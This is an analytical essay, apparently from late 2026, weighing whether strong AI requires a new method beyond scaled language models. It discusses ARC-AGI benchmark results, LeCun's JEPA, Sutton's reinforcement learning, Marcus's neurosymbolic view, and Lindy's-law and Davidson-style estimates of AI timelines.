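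Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*, written around 2023, explains why the goal for AI keeps moving. Some parts of a problem can't be seen until the easier parts are solved. A driverless car has to stay in its lane before it can drive far enough to meet a fire engine blocking the road. By 2023 driverless cars had covered millions of miles, and their makers were still discovering new difficulties. One car drove into wet concrete, and pranksters stopped others by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. On this view, moving the goal is an honest response to learning more about the problem.

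Bailey's conclusion fits chess well and driving fairly well, but it works best when each success comes from a separate program. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Fable 5.2 wrote Mollick's economics paper, built his literature site and turned a small keyboard into a games console. When one system keeps succeeding at tasks nobody built it for, each new success is at least some evidence of general ability.

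Second Thoughts anticipated this objection with a comparison to tennis. A player who wins Wimbledon and then the US Open has done the same thing twice, and nobody expects that player to win the Tour de France next. The article argued that AI's successes in 2023 were all on tasks that needed no background knowledge of a particular project and that a qualified person could do in a few minutes without revising. AI is clearly no longer limited to such short tasks, since models now work for hours and correct their own mistakes. The need for project knowledge has also become less of a limit, as OpenAI's agents now complete nearly half of the real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

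Although researchers keep finding new difficulties, their number may be limited, and each round may leave less to solve than the one before. Waymo's cars, for example, now carry passengers in several cities with nobody at the wheel.

Critics can avoid being accused of changing their standards by saying in advance which result would change their minds. The Remote Labor Index is useful here because its projects were chosen when the best agent could do almost none of them. If a model reaches 95 per cent, a sceptic could still fairly object that each project comes with a fixed brief, so the index doesn't test whether an AI can decide what needs doing or learn a job over several months. But sceptics can already make that objection at the current score of 41 per cent, and it will be more convincing from someone who makes it now.

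## Whether strong AI needs a different method

Step 2 of the argument is that scaled language models will stay weak AI and that strong AI needs a different method. It depends on identifying something that language models lack, such as the ability to learn a job over several months. Pointing to the shortcomings of today's models is not enough, because next year's models might not share them. Critics have therefore relied either on a general warning about progress or on particular abilities that they think scaling cannot supply.

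### The first-step fallacy

In the 1960s the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel complained that AI researchers treated each early success as a first step toward a goal they were sure to reach. He called this the first-step fallacy. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI research for decades, compared it to climbing a hill and concluding that a longer climb would reach the sky.

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said that machines could now think, learn and create. He predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40.

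Bar-Hillel's argument shows that progress in weak AI doesn't imply that strong AI is imminent. A particular method could still lead there, since early progress sometimes does lead to the goal. *Transformer* describes the perceptron, a brain-inspired algorithm that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed in the late 1950s. The New York Times reported that it would one day walk, talk, see, write and be conscious. By 1971 most of the field preferred hand-written rules, and Rosenblatt looked like a perfect example of the mistake Bar-Hillel described. But today's language models consist of units much like his, stacked in enormous numbers. His critics were wrong to reject his approach, even though his admirers expected results too soon.

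Dreyfus also drew a stronger conclusion than the fallacy supports. He saw no reason to think that AI research was making any progress towards its goal, but early success can be some evidence without being a guarantee. Suppose someone thinks it as likely as not that language models lead to strong AI. A new model then passes a test that it would pass 90 per cent of the time if they do, and 60 per cent of the time if they are a dead end. The probability that they lead to strong AI rises from 50 to 60 per cent. The rise would be much smaller for a test like chess, which a dead-end method can pass almost as easily.

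Seymour Papert, an early AI researcher at MIT, accused Dreyfus of a different mistake in a 1968 reply. Daily Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* reproduces his complaint that Dreyfus treated his inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe that none could exist. Anyone who claims that language models will never acquire some ability risks the same mistake, unless they can explain what would prevent it.

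### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that strong AI needs something else may mean any of these:

- **Size is not enough.** Larger versions of today's models, trained in the same way, will not become strong AI.
- **Text is not enough.** No system trained mainly on text will become strong AI.
- **Deep networks are not enough.** No transformer, or no deep network of any kind, will become strong AI.

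The leading companies largely accept that making models larger will not be enough to produce strong AI. That could be true even if strong AI were close, because the missing parts might be the kind of improvements that developers make every year.

The claim about text would be a bigger obstacle, but it has become harder to apply because the leading models now also learn from images and from their own attempts at tasks. Only the claim about deep networks would make the whole approach since 2012 a dead end. The best-known critics of scaling don't hold that view, because LeCun, Sutton, Sutskever and Hooker all build deep networks, and Marcus wants to combine deep networks with something else.

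Even if scaling alone can't reach strong AI, closing the gap might not take a method as new as the transformer was. Programmers competing to train a small language model quickly have cut the training time fifteenfold through 21 separate changes, none of them revolutionary. The transformer also built on earlier work, since researchers had already been using attention, its central idea, in translation systems for about three years.

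### Models of the physical world

Yann LeCun thinks a system that learns from text misses most of what people know about how the world behaves. His alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA).

A generative video model learns by predicting missing pixels, whereas JEPA learns by predicting a summary of them. An encoder, itself a neural network, turns the visible part of a video into a list of numbers. A second encoder does the same for the hidden part, such as the next few seconds. A third network, the predictor, tries to work out the second list from the first. If the system controls a robot, the predictor also receives the robot's planned action. Training reduces the distance between the guess and the real list:

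error = ‖P(E(x), a) − E′(y)‖

Here x is the visible part, y is the hidden part, a is the action, E and E′ are the encoders and P is the predictor. In a video of a car passing a tree, the system has to predict where the car will be, but the encoders can leave out the movement of each leaf. The main danger is that they leave out everything and produce the same list for every video, so the predictions would always be correct but useless. Training needs extra rules to prevent this.

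A robot can then plan by predicting the results of several sequences of actions and choosing the one that ends nearest to its goal. Transformer reports that a robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2 moved, on command, objects it had never seen before. LeCun also wants a second system that acts and learns from the results, trained alongside the one that watches.

JEPA supports the claim about text but not the claim about deep networks, since V-JEPA 2 is built from transformers. There is also some evidence against the claim about text. On RoboDojo, a benchmark in which an AI controls a simulated two-armed robot using camera images, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent. Fable 5.1, from about ten weeks earlier, scored 27.6 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Anthropic's announcement, quoted in Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New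 Bazooka*, says the model beat most systems built specifically to control robots. It also improved on tasks it had not been explicitly trained to do, and it controlled real robots that solved a puzzle cube and unscrewed a bottle cap.

These are the company's own demonstrations, and a simulated robot doesn't encounter problems such as a worn gripper or a wet floor. Since Fable 5.2 handles images as well as text, its success doesn't show that text alone is enough. But its success counts against the claim that a language model can't be extended to the physical world, and LeCun's argument that strong AI requires a different method depends on that claim.

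### Learning from experience

Ilya Sutskever now calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and says "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers." He thinks models generalise much worse than people. A person can learn a skill from a few examples and cope when the task changes a little, while a model may need thousands of examples and still fail.

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, objects to how language models get their knowledge. They learn from what people have written, and then their parameters stop changing. He wants systems that learn as animals do, by acting and correcting themselves for as long as they run. In the 1980s he and Andrew Barto worked out a way to do this, called temporal difference learning:

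V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is how well the learner expects things to go from situation s. After one step it receives a reward r and reaches situation s′. It then moves its old estimate towards a new one based on r and V(s′), with α setting the size of the correction and γ setting how much later rewards count. Similarly, a driver who meets a traffic jam revises the expected arrival time at once instead of waiting to arrive. The brain's dopamine system appears to use much the same rule.

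Sara Hooker, whose data on model size made her a leading sceptic of scaling, shares part of this concern. She has since founded a company to build models that keep adapting after release.

Learning by trial and error can still be slow, though. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, first imitated human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years before it reached the top league. Someone who played for 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have about 23 years of practice, so AlphaStar needed at least 2,500 times as much. Waymo's cars also need far more practice at driving than people do.

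Some sceptics conclude that such systems have a fixed set of skills, however large, and that general intelligence is the ability to learn new ones. AlphaStar's results, for example, levelled off within the top league, and some leading players suspected this was because it kept facing the same few hundred opponents. These opponents could study its habits and learn to beat it, but AlphaStar could not learn their habits.

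The usual reply is that a language model can also learn inside its context window, the text it can read at once. If someone gives it the rules of an invented game, it will play by them without any change to its parameters. The best evidence of how much a model can learn this way comes from a series of tests called ARC-AGI.

### The ARC tests

In 2019 François Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills and introduced the first ARC test. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A puzzle takes a person about 30 seconds on average, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent.

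Size alone made very little difference to models' scores on the test. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that GPT-4.5 scored about 10 per cent, though it was far larger than earlier models. As late as March 2026, models without step-by-step reasoning still did badly. In the abstract of a 2025 talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet wrote that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization". These results are the best evidence for the claim about size. But OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3, then made rapid progress on the test, and they were still language models.

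The foundation released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Its puzzles combine several rules and take people about five minutes each. o3 scored 3 per cent. On the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* argued that slow or absent progress on problems that people find easy was strong evidence against strong AI arriving very soon. Another sceptical post there, *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, described the GPT models' results on the test as mostly a flat line.

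The line has not stayed flat. The scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results* and the foundation's earlier reports, and they include ARC-AGI-3, which followed in March 2026:

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | May 2025 | 3% | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 37.6% | |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 95.0% | 99.9% |
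| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 95.8% | 100% |

The same forum essay maintained that even a score of 100 per cent would not show that a system was strong AI. That is right, but if failing the test is evidence against strong AI, passing it must be at least weak evidence for it.

The foundation itself has doubts about what the ARC-AGI-2 scores mean. A developer can ask a model to invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the solutions until it has practised on millions. The foundation believes that something like this has happened, by design or by accident. In its tests, Gemini 3 correctly worked out which colour each number in a puzzle stood for without being told, so it had evidently seen many ARC puzzles.

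### ARC-AGI-3

The foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to be harder to practise for. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Players aren't told the rules or the goal, so they have to work out both by exploring, and plan how to reach the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and later ones combine ideas from earlier ones.

The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols. To check that two games were different enough, they tested whether one program could solve both and be at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. They also had a program press keys at random for up to a million steps, to make sure random play couldn't beat any level after the first.

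The score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many moves a player needs, so it tests learning from little experience. A model that tried everything would eventually finish but would score badly. For comparison, the foundation had about 500 members of the public play the games and took the median number of moves among those who completed each level.

In spring 2026 the best models scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation studied 160 recorded games by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found systematic errors in their reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. By September GPT-6 Astra had a nearly perfect score. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people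 to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games, but once a model understood a game, it generally played about as efficiently as a person.

That is strong evidence against the claim that language models can't learn from little experience. Astra's parameters did not change while it played, so it did all its learning about a game in its context window.

The comparison with people has some limits. The foundation counts only moves that change the game, so a model can think for any length of time between them. Astra's run cost about $19,000, while the foundation estimates that a human brain uses less than a tenth of a cent of electricity on one game. Developers also had five months beforehand to study the public games, and it is impossible to tell from the scores how much practice on similar games contributed.

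### How much depends on memory

Astra's score also depended on its set-up. It scored 62.7 per cent in the foundation's standard set-up, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9 per cent in a set-up that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and compressed long conversations. The gap remained in November, when *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3 per cent in the standard set-up and 100 in the other. Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard ranking on 81.2 per cent. The July scores in the table come from the standard set-up, so part of the leap between July and September reflects the change of set-up. The leap was still large in the standard set-up alone, from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent for OpenAI's models.

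Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that every customer can use but rules out software custom-made for the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That seems fair, since we wouldn't test a person's ability to learn by wiping their memory after every move.

The difference between the set-ups suggests that better memory can produce some of the improvement that critics expect from a new way of learning. The winners of the contest's 2026 paper prize gave a model a complete record of what it had seen and done and let it search that record with code, which is ordinary engineering compared with the invention of the transformer.

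But an ARC game takes a person at most about 20 minutes, while six months in a job is around 1,000 hours, some 3,000 times as long. An employee picks up thousands of connected facts about colleagues, customers and old decisions that nobody has written down. A model would have to find the relevant facts in its notes each time it needed them. ARC-AGI-3 can't show whether searching notes is a good enough substitute for learning from practice over months.

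### What a perfect score can't settle

A high ARC score doesn't require general ability. Yi-Chia Chen's entry to the 2026 contest, built with the Austrian group Fields Model, scored 91.25 per cent on private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, compared with about 24 per cent for the previous year's winner. *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, a press release, says that the system ran with no internet connection and used open-source AI. According to Faisal, a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard. That is close to Claude Opus 4.5's December 2025 score on a different set of puzzles, but a model that small could not do most of what Opus 4.5 does.

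The score therefore means more for a general model than for one built to solve puzzles, and more on the first attempt at a new kind of test than on the tenth. It can refute the claim that language models will never adapt to unfamiliar tasks, but it can't show that they have everything else strong AI requires.

The claim that people can solve 100 per cent of ARC-AGI-2 means that at least two of the two to ten people who tried each puzzle solved it. The figure is weak evidence of how many puzzles one typical person would solve.

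When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not be proof of strong AI, and it still says so. Its games have fixed rules and a definite way to win, unlike most of the world. ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will test whether AI can come up with new ideas. The foundation calls the lack of this ability the "invention gap".

### Symbols and rules

Gary Marcus thinks neural networks are good at recognising patterns but unreliable at applying a rule to every case. He wants hybrid systems, called neurosymbolic, that combine them with explicit symbols and rules, like those of algebra or ordinary programming. Some of the best evidence for his view is that reasoning models do badly on long sums.

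*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) tests how well a symbolic method can perform without any neural network. Its program, AlexNot, searches for short programs that reproduce a puzzle's examples and keeps the ones that compress the data best. AlexNot scored 13.33 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of ordinary processor time on each. Combined with the winning neural system of 2025, which had scored about 24 per cent, it reached 31.53 per cent. The scores come from different sets of puzzles, so the gain is approximate, but the result supports Marcus's view that the two approaches work better together. Case and Danger don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

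Large language models went on to score above 95 per cent on the same test, with no symbolic part added by hand. This fits the argument of Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods which use more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods into which researchers built their own understanding. In the 1970s, for instance, researchers built a program from hundreds of if-then rules based on doctors' explanations of how they recognised bacterial infections, so it lacked any knowledge the doctors could not put into words.

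Supporters of scaling often cite Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", but Sutton isn't one of them. The general methods he had in mind were search and learning, whereas language models rely heavily on human knowledge from text. He thinks systems that learn from their own experience may eventually overtake language models, for the same reason that learning overtook hand-written rules. The essay is a good argument against adding rules by hand, but it does little to support any particular kind of network.

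Marcus could reply that the successful models use symbols too. While playing ARC-AGI-3, Astra invented a shorthand for the objects in each game, their positions and its planned moves. In a separate trial where it could run code, it wrote separate programs for finding its way through a guarded maze, for combat and for predicting patrols, then checked its predictions against what happened. The people in the foundation's tests had no such tools, so this trial was not a fair comparison with them. Marcus was right that symbols help, but a neural network produced these without anyone having to build them in. That weakens the case that strong AI needs a different method to supply them.

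### Whether generality has run out

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk on LessWrong, made a broader argument in *A Bear Case* in March 2025. He expected none of the known ways of improving AI to lead to strong AI. Models would keep improving, but the improvements would have less and less to do with general intelligence. In his view, a model can solve problems whose solutions are in its training data, along with others very similar to them, but its abilities don't join up into general competence. More training adds to the problems it can solve, and he thought people mistake this for general ability because they don't know what the training data contain. In the discussion that followed, he said the approach had used up most of its potential for general reasoning by GPT-3.5.

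Ruthenis wrote down predictions that could fail, which few people on either side have done so clearly. Several have failed. He thought that reinforcement learning would make models reliable at fixed tasks and that they would fall flat outside them, but Astra did very well on unfamiliar games. He expected GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 to bring "subtle quality-of-life improvements and meaningless benchmark jumps". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* instead credits the model with help in solving long-standing open problems in mathematics. (He had in mind models with thousands of times more pretraining compute than GPT-4, so GPT-6 is not a clean test of that prediction.)

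He also thought that software agents failed once a program became complex enough. In November, according to Hindustan Times, Claude Fable 5.2 started from an empty folder, coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days and produced a working operating system. This is impressive, but it is weaker evidence against his view than the games, since the code of several operating systems is freely available and must be in the training data.

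Ruthenis's scatter of points has more difficulty explaining mathematics. Nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis, so its proof can't have been in the training data, though many of the ideas behind it surely were. A defender could say that the proof lies close to problems the model had seen, but if any problem counts as close once a model has solved it, the theory can't predict which problems models will fail at. Ruthenis doubted that longer reasoning would lead to mathematics being solved, and warned that if it did, the rest of his predictions might be invalid. Mathematics is not solved in the sense that AI can prove anything it is asked to, but AI has made enough progress for his warning to apply.

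Some of his predictions have held up better. He expected reinforcement learning to help little except on work that a computer can check, and models still lag on open-ended work, though they have improved at it. He also said that scientists who give an AI a problem they already know is promising have done most of the work themselves. This is a reasonable criticism of many supposed AI discoveries, but it is much less convincing for the Riemann hypothesis, because although a person chose that problem, everyone who had tried to solve it had failed.

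Ruthenis thought that only a few important ideas were missing and that one of them might be a slight change to the language model, so he did not conclude that strong AI was necessarily far off.

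## How soon a different method could arrive

If step 2 is right, strong AI needs a change as large as the arrival of deep learning or the transformer. According to step 3, such a change is far off, but nobody can test that claim without putting a number of years on "far off". Ten years is a fair threshold, because hardly anyone who expected strong AI within a decade would call it far off.

### Sceptics who expect strong AI fairly soon

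Steven Byrnes expects language models to plateau, but he doesn't think this puts strong AI many decades away. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, a 2023 post that he still stands by, he was fairly sure that strong AI would not arrive in 2023, thought it probably would not arrive in 2024, and was less sure about later years. AI research had changed enormously over the previous 10 or 20 years, and he expected it to change as much over the next 10 or 20. He thought that was "more than enough time" for researchers to invent, refine and scale up techniques that did not yet exist.

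Byrnes's argument shows that nobody can rule out a new method within 20 years, but it doesn't show that one will arrive. His own verdict was "Maybe, maybe not." The argument is a good reply to someone confident of a long wait, but a weaker one to someone who only thinks a long wait is more likely than a short one.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, a June 2025 post, Steven Byrnes gave a rough estimate of "probably 5 to 25 years", or between 2030 and 2050. He defends the early date by pointing out that the field had no large language models in 2018 and had GPT-4 by 2023, and that deep learning was a backwater as recently as 2012. He thinks it could take until 2050 because simple ideas sometimes take decades to discover, and he doubts that researchers are close enough to succeed within five years.

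The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel took a similar position in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He argued that AI had not spread further through the economy because the models lacked the necessary abilities, rather than because companies were slow to adopt it. He still expected strong AI "in the next decade or two".

### A method that needs little compute

Byrnes also thinks a new method might hardly need scaling up. His evidence is the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which has about 100 million repeating units with roughly six layers each. He regards it as a single general-purpose learning algorithm that starts out knowing almost nothing. The same design has let people learn to farm, do physics and build rockets, none of which their ancestors did on the savannah. He reasons that the algorithm must be fairly simple, because the instructions for building the cortex have to fit in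 the genome, which is small. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the six layers do, and none has led to a simulation with any practical use. Byrnes concludes that there is a powerful learning algorithm that no one has discovered yet.

He guesses that a human-level version could be trained from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the compute that developers were using in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the new method would take about 2 × 10²². He also expects that getting from the method's first impressive results to AI that far surpasses people would take at most about 30 person-years of work, which might be done in two years or less.

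If he is right, benchmark trends would give almost no warning, because the new method would not appear on the charts until it was nearly finished. But we can't tell from his argument when somebody will have the idea. One commenter on the post noted that neuroscientists still haven't found the brain's core algorithm, though their field is fairly old, and saw no compelling reason to expect a much better method in the next 5 or 10 years.

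Another commenter accepted that a new method might come but expected it to develop more slowly. Language models also have a simple core, which an expert could explain in about 30 pages, yet they took many years of research. The commenter expected the first versions of a new method to be weak. It would first become useful on a very large cluster of chips, and doing the same on a gaming card would take more than another year. The history of the transformer fits this forecast better than it fits Byrnes's account.

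Evolution is another reason to expect useful early versions. It improves brains in small steps, and each step has to help the animal, so an incomplete copy of the brain's algorithm should be useful too. A third commenter replied that people might not copy the parts in the order evolution added them. Engineers developed the steam engine gradually, but a copy of a modern one may do nothing until the last part is in place.

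Researchers have already built several alternatives to the transformer, including RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* observed that these match the transformer without substantially exceeding it, and took this as a sign that most gains come from scale rather than design. Someone else replied that the whole approach could be what limits them. Byrnes would agree, so their similar performance does little to show which view is right.

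Byrnes had to explain why nobody has found such a valuable algorithm yet. He sensibly concluded that some things are just hard to find, and one of his examples was the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved in 2025 despite a million-dollar prize. The proof came 17 months later. This supports his point that a problem can go unsolved for a very long time and then be solved suddenly. It also weakens his claim that language models would help in the search for a new method only as ordinary research tools do, like a programming library. A model that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis is much more than that, although having ideas about learning algorithms may take different abilities from proving theorems.

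### Alexander's waiting-time argument

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander tries to estimate when the next method might arrive. He starts by asking when AI research went wrong. He argues that strong AI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. LeCun thinks the mistake came with language models, so in his view the field needs to replace the transformer, which is nine years old. If the mistake came earlier, the field needs to replace deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010.

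He then applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that comedians at a New York delicatessen came up with to guess how long a show would run. It says that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. If a method has stood for *a* years, the chance of waiting more than *t* further years for its successor is:

a / (a + t)

The formula assumes that today is a random moment in the method's period of dominance. On that assumption, there is a 25 per cent chance that the period is in its last quarter, so that the time left is at most a third of the time already gone. For the transformer, which has been dominant for nine years, that means at most three more years. There is a 50 per cent chance that the period is in its second half, so that at most nine years remain.

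Alexander concludes that someone who thinks language models are a dead end should still see a 25 per cent chance of a successor arriving within three to five years. He notes that people who think language models will be enough to reach strong AI expect it in about the same time. He therefore thinks the need for a new method doesn't justify assuming that strong AI is indefinitely far off.

The table extends his calculation and adds a clock that he does not use, which starts with the founding of AI research in 1956:

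| Clock | Years so far | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successor to the transformer | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years | 53% |
| Successor to deep learning | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years | 38% |
| Strong AI itself | 70 | 23 years | 70 years | 210 years | 13% |

The formula gives a 25 per cent chance that someone finds a successor to the transformer within 3 years, and a 25 per cent chance that nobody does within 27. Alexander treats his figures as an upper bound on the wait, because the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented rate and AI may soon help them. But good ideas get harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. He thinks these two effects usually cancel out over time, but that the growth in researchers currently has the larger effect.

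The estimate depends more on which waiting period is used than on any of this. Seventy years without strong AI makes it look distant, while nine years without a successor to the transformer makes a successor look fairly close. Both periods are valid to use because strong AI and a successor to the transformer are different events.

### How much to read into seventy years of failure

Tom Davidson applied almost the same rule to strong AI in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He counted 64 years of failure from 1956 and estimated the chance of success in the 16 years to 2036. The chance of waiting longer than 16 years is 64 / (64 + 16), or 80 per cent, which leaves a 20 per cent chance of strong AI by 2036.

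Davidson rejected this answer because the rule is far too optimistic about young fields. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to his report, points out that the rule would have given the researchers who founded AI in 1956 a 50 per cent chance of success in the first year and 91 per cent in the first ten. Alexander's formula has the same fault. A year after the transformer appeared, it would have given an 89 per cent chance of a successor by 2026, and he thinks none has come.

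To fix this, Davidson estimated how likely success in the first year would have looked before anyone had tried. Based on how long other ambitious technologies and famous mathematical conjectures had taken, he chose 1 in 300, with a plausible range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. In the formula, this has the same effect as adding about 300 years of failure to the record, and it lowers the chance of strong AI by 2036 from 20 to 4 per cent.

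He got higher figures by counting effort instead of years. The chance was 8 per cent when he measured effort by the work of AI researchers, and 15 per cent when he used the compute in the largest training runs. Both inputs were growing quickly, so the years to 2036 would contain far more attempts than the same number of earlier years. His overall estimate was 8 per cent, and he found anything from 1 to 18 per cent plausible.

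Davidson's estimate is the best numerical support for step 3, but it deliberately leaves out most of what people know about AI. He imagined someone isolated since 1956 who learned each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that strong AI had not arrived. In 2022 Epoch AI thought that leaving out other evidence made the near-term estimates too high, because AI at the time was obviously not close to strong AI. Someone who came out of isolation in December 2026 and saw what AI had done in mathematics would surely raise the estimate.

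Davidson himself warned against reading too much into the failures. He found that an estimate much below 5 per cent for strong AI by 2036 would have to come mainly from a belief, held before the research started, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years. Seventy years of failure is consistent with a problem that takes that long, but also with one that takes eighty years.

### One new method may not be enough

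A successor to the transformer could arrive without leading to strong AI. It might predict video better but learn no faster from experience, or strong AI might need two such advances.

Suppose that successors arrive at a steady average rate, with a 50 per cent chance of at least one in any nine years. The chance of at least one in the next ten years is then 54 per cent. If strong AI needs two successors, the chance that both arrive in that time is 18 per cent. If it needs only one, but each new method has a one in three chance of being the right one, the chance that the right one arrives in that time is 23 per cent.

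Alexander's figures are therefore too high as estimates of when strong AI will arrive. He gives them for the arrival of a method, then uses them for the arrival of what the method might make possible.

Davidson also tried versions of his calculation in which strong AI requires several achievements. These lowered the chance of success in the first decades of research but left his estimate for 2036 about the same, because researchers might already have made some of the achievements by 2020. Both calculations are reasonable. The 18 per cent applies if two big advances are still to come, while Davidson's estimate applies if we know only that strong AI takes several advances, and not how many are left.

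### Past changes of method

AI has had few changes of method to learn from, and the length of each wait depends on when one starts counting. Alexander lists neural networks (1950s), the multi-layer perceptron (1967), modern deep learning (2010), the transformer (2017), chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) and test-time compute (2024). The table gives the time from invention to wide use for three of them.

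| Method | Invention | Wide use | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 1950s | early 2010s | more than 50 years |
| Transformer | 2017 | 2022, with ChatGPT | 5 years |
| Reasoning models | 2024, with o1 | 2025 | about a year |

The next method could take longer than the months this pattern suggests, because the changes also got smaller. Reasoning models kept the transformer and the pretrained base model and only added a new stage of training. Their central technique, reinforcement learning, dates from the 1980s, so they took about 40 years if the count starts there.

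The next method may already have been published, in which case part of the wait is already over. Neural networks seemed unpromising for decades, and any of today's rivals to the language model could be in the same position. This possibility makes a short wait more plausible, but nobody can tell which rival it would be, if any, so the timing remains unpredictable.

Alexander thinks new methods have mostly allowed scaling to continue after an older method stopped turning extra compute into results efficiently. If so, the next method will probably start wherever language models stop and improve at about the same rate. A forecaster could then extrapolate the current trend without knowing whether language models lead all the way to strong AI.

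The transformer fits this description well. In experiments by Gundlach and his colleagues, its advantage over the older LSTM design grew with compute, so progress could continue past the point where the LSTM would have needed too much compute to keep improving.

Reasoning models seem to have sped up progress, since capabilities began rising about twice as fast in 2024, the year they arrived. Forecasts changed much more than the trend did. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how expected dates for strong AI moved earlier after o1 and o3, later during 2025, and earlier again in early 2026. Throughout, AI had "gradually but relentlessly been getting a bit more useful every month".

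The long gap on Alexander's list, from 1967 to 2010, counts against his argument. No better version of neural networks was ready to take over during that time, and the field spent much of it on hand-written rules. This was partly because computers were too slow to show what neural networks could do. If that was the whole reason, another such gap is unlikely. But if researchers were also short of ideas, more compute would not have helped them much, and a field that runs out of ways to improve language models could get stuck for a long time.

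### Whether existing chips would shorten the wait

Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but Alexander argues that developers spent most of that time scaling up. Now that they have done so, a company that believed in a new method could quickly train it at enormous scale. Byrnes agrees that the next method would avoid much of this delay, because the world now has huge data centres and many trained engineers.

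If a new method took five years to develop, it would have to arrive within the next five years to produce strong AI within ten. On the nine-year clock, the chance of that is 36 per cent. If development took one year, the method could arrive as late as nine years from now, and the chance would rise to 50 per cent.

80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites Epoch AI's finding that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. A commenter on Byrnes's post estimated that a human brain does roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP in a lifetime, and that a training run of that size cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 five years later. The 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4 would be enough for about 1,700 such runs. Researchers trying brain-like methods can therefore fail many more times than their predecessors could, and the commenter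 thought this made a breakthrough in the next decade more likely. Even so, the commenter estimated only about a 20 per cent chance of strong AI in the next ten years if progress on language models fizzles out.

But Alexander probably overstates how much of the five years was spent on scaling. He lists training on human feedback as a separate landmark in 2022, so a successful chatbot took that long partly because it needed another idea. A new method would presumably need further ideas that nobody can have until they start working with it.

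The chips may not suit the new method either. Companies bought them to run transformers, which do a lot of arithmetic on large blocks of numbers. One of Byrnes's commenters argued that the brain depends more on moving signals between distant neurons, that current chips handle this kind of communication poorly, and that nobody would make much progress with only one or two chips.

More chips also cannot speed up the outside world. A system that learns from experience, as Sutton wants, may have to wait for a customer to reply or a plant to grow. Simulations avoid this wait for games and some robot tasks, but no good simulator exists for six months of office work.

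### Whether companies neglect the alternatives

Chollet has raised the opposite worry, that the success of language models delays whatever comes next. Alexander also expects leading companies to avoid the risk of a new method while scaling still works, but he thinks the delay would end quickly if scaling stopped working. He predicts a few months of confusion while companies tried the proposals they already had, after which progress would resume where it left off.

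He gives no evidence that the companies have such proposals ready, and outsiders can't easily check. "A few months" also looks optimistic. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and a single large training run can take months. A company would probably need several attempts, so a year or two seems more realistic, even if one of the proposals is right.

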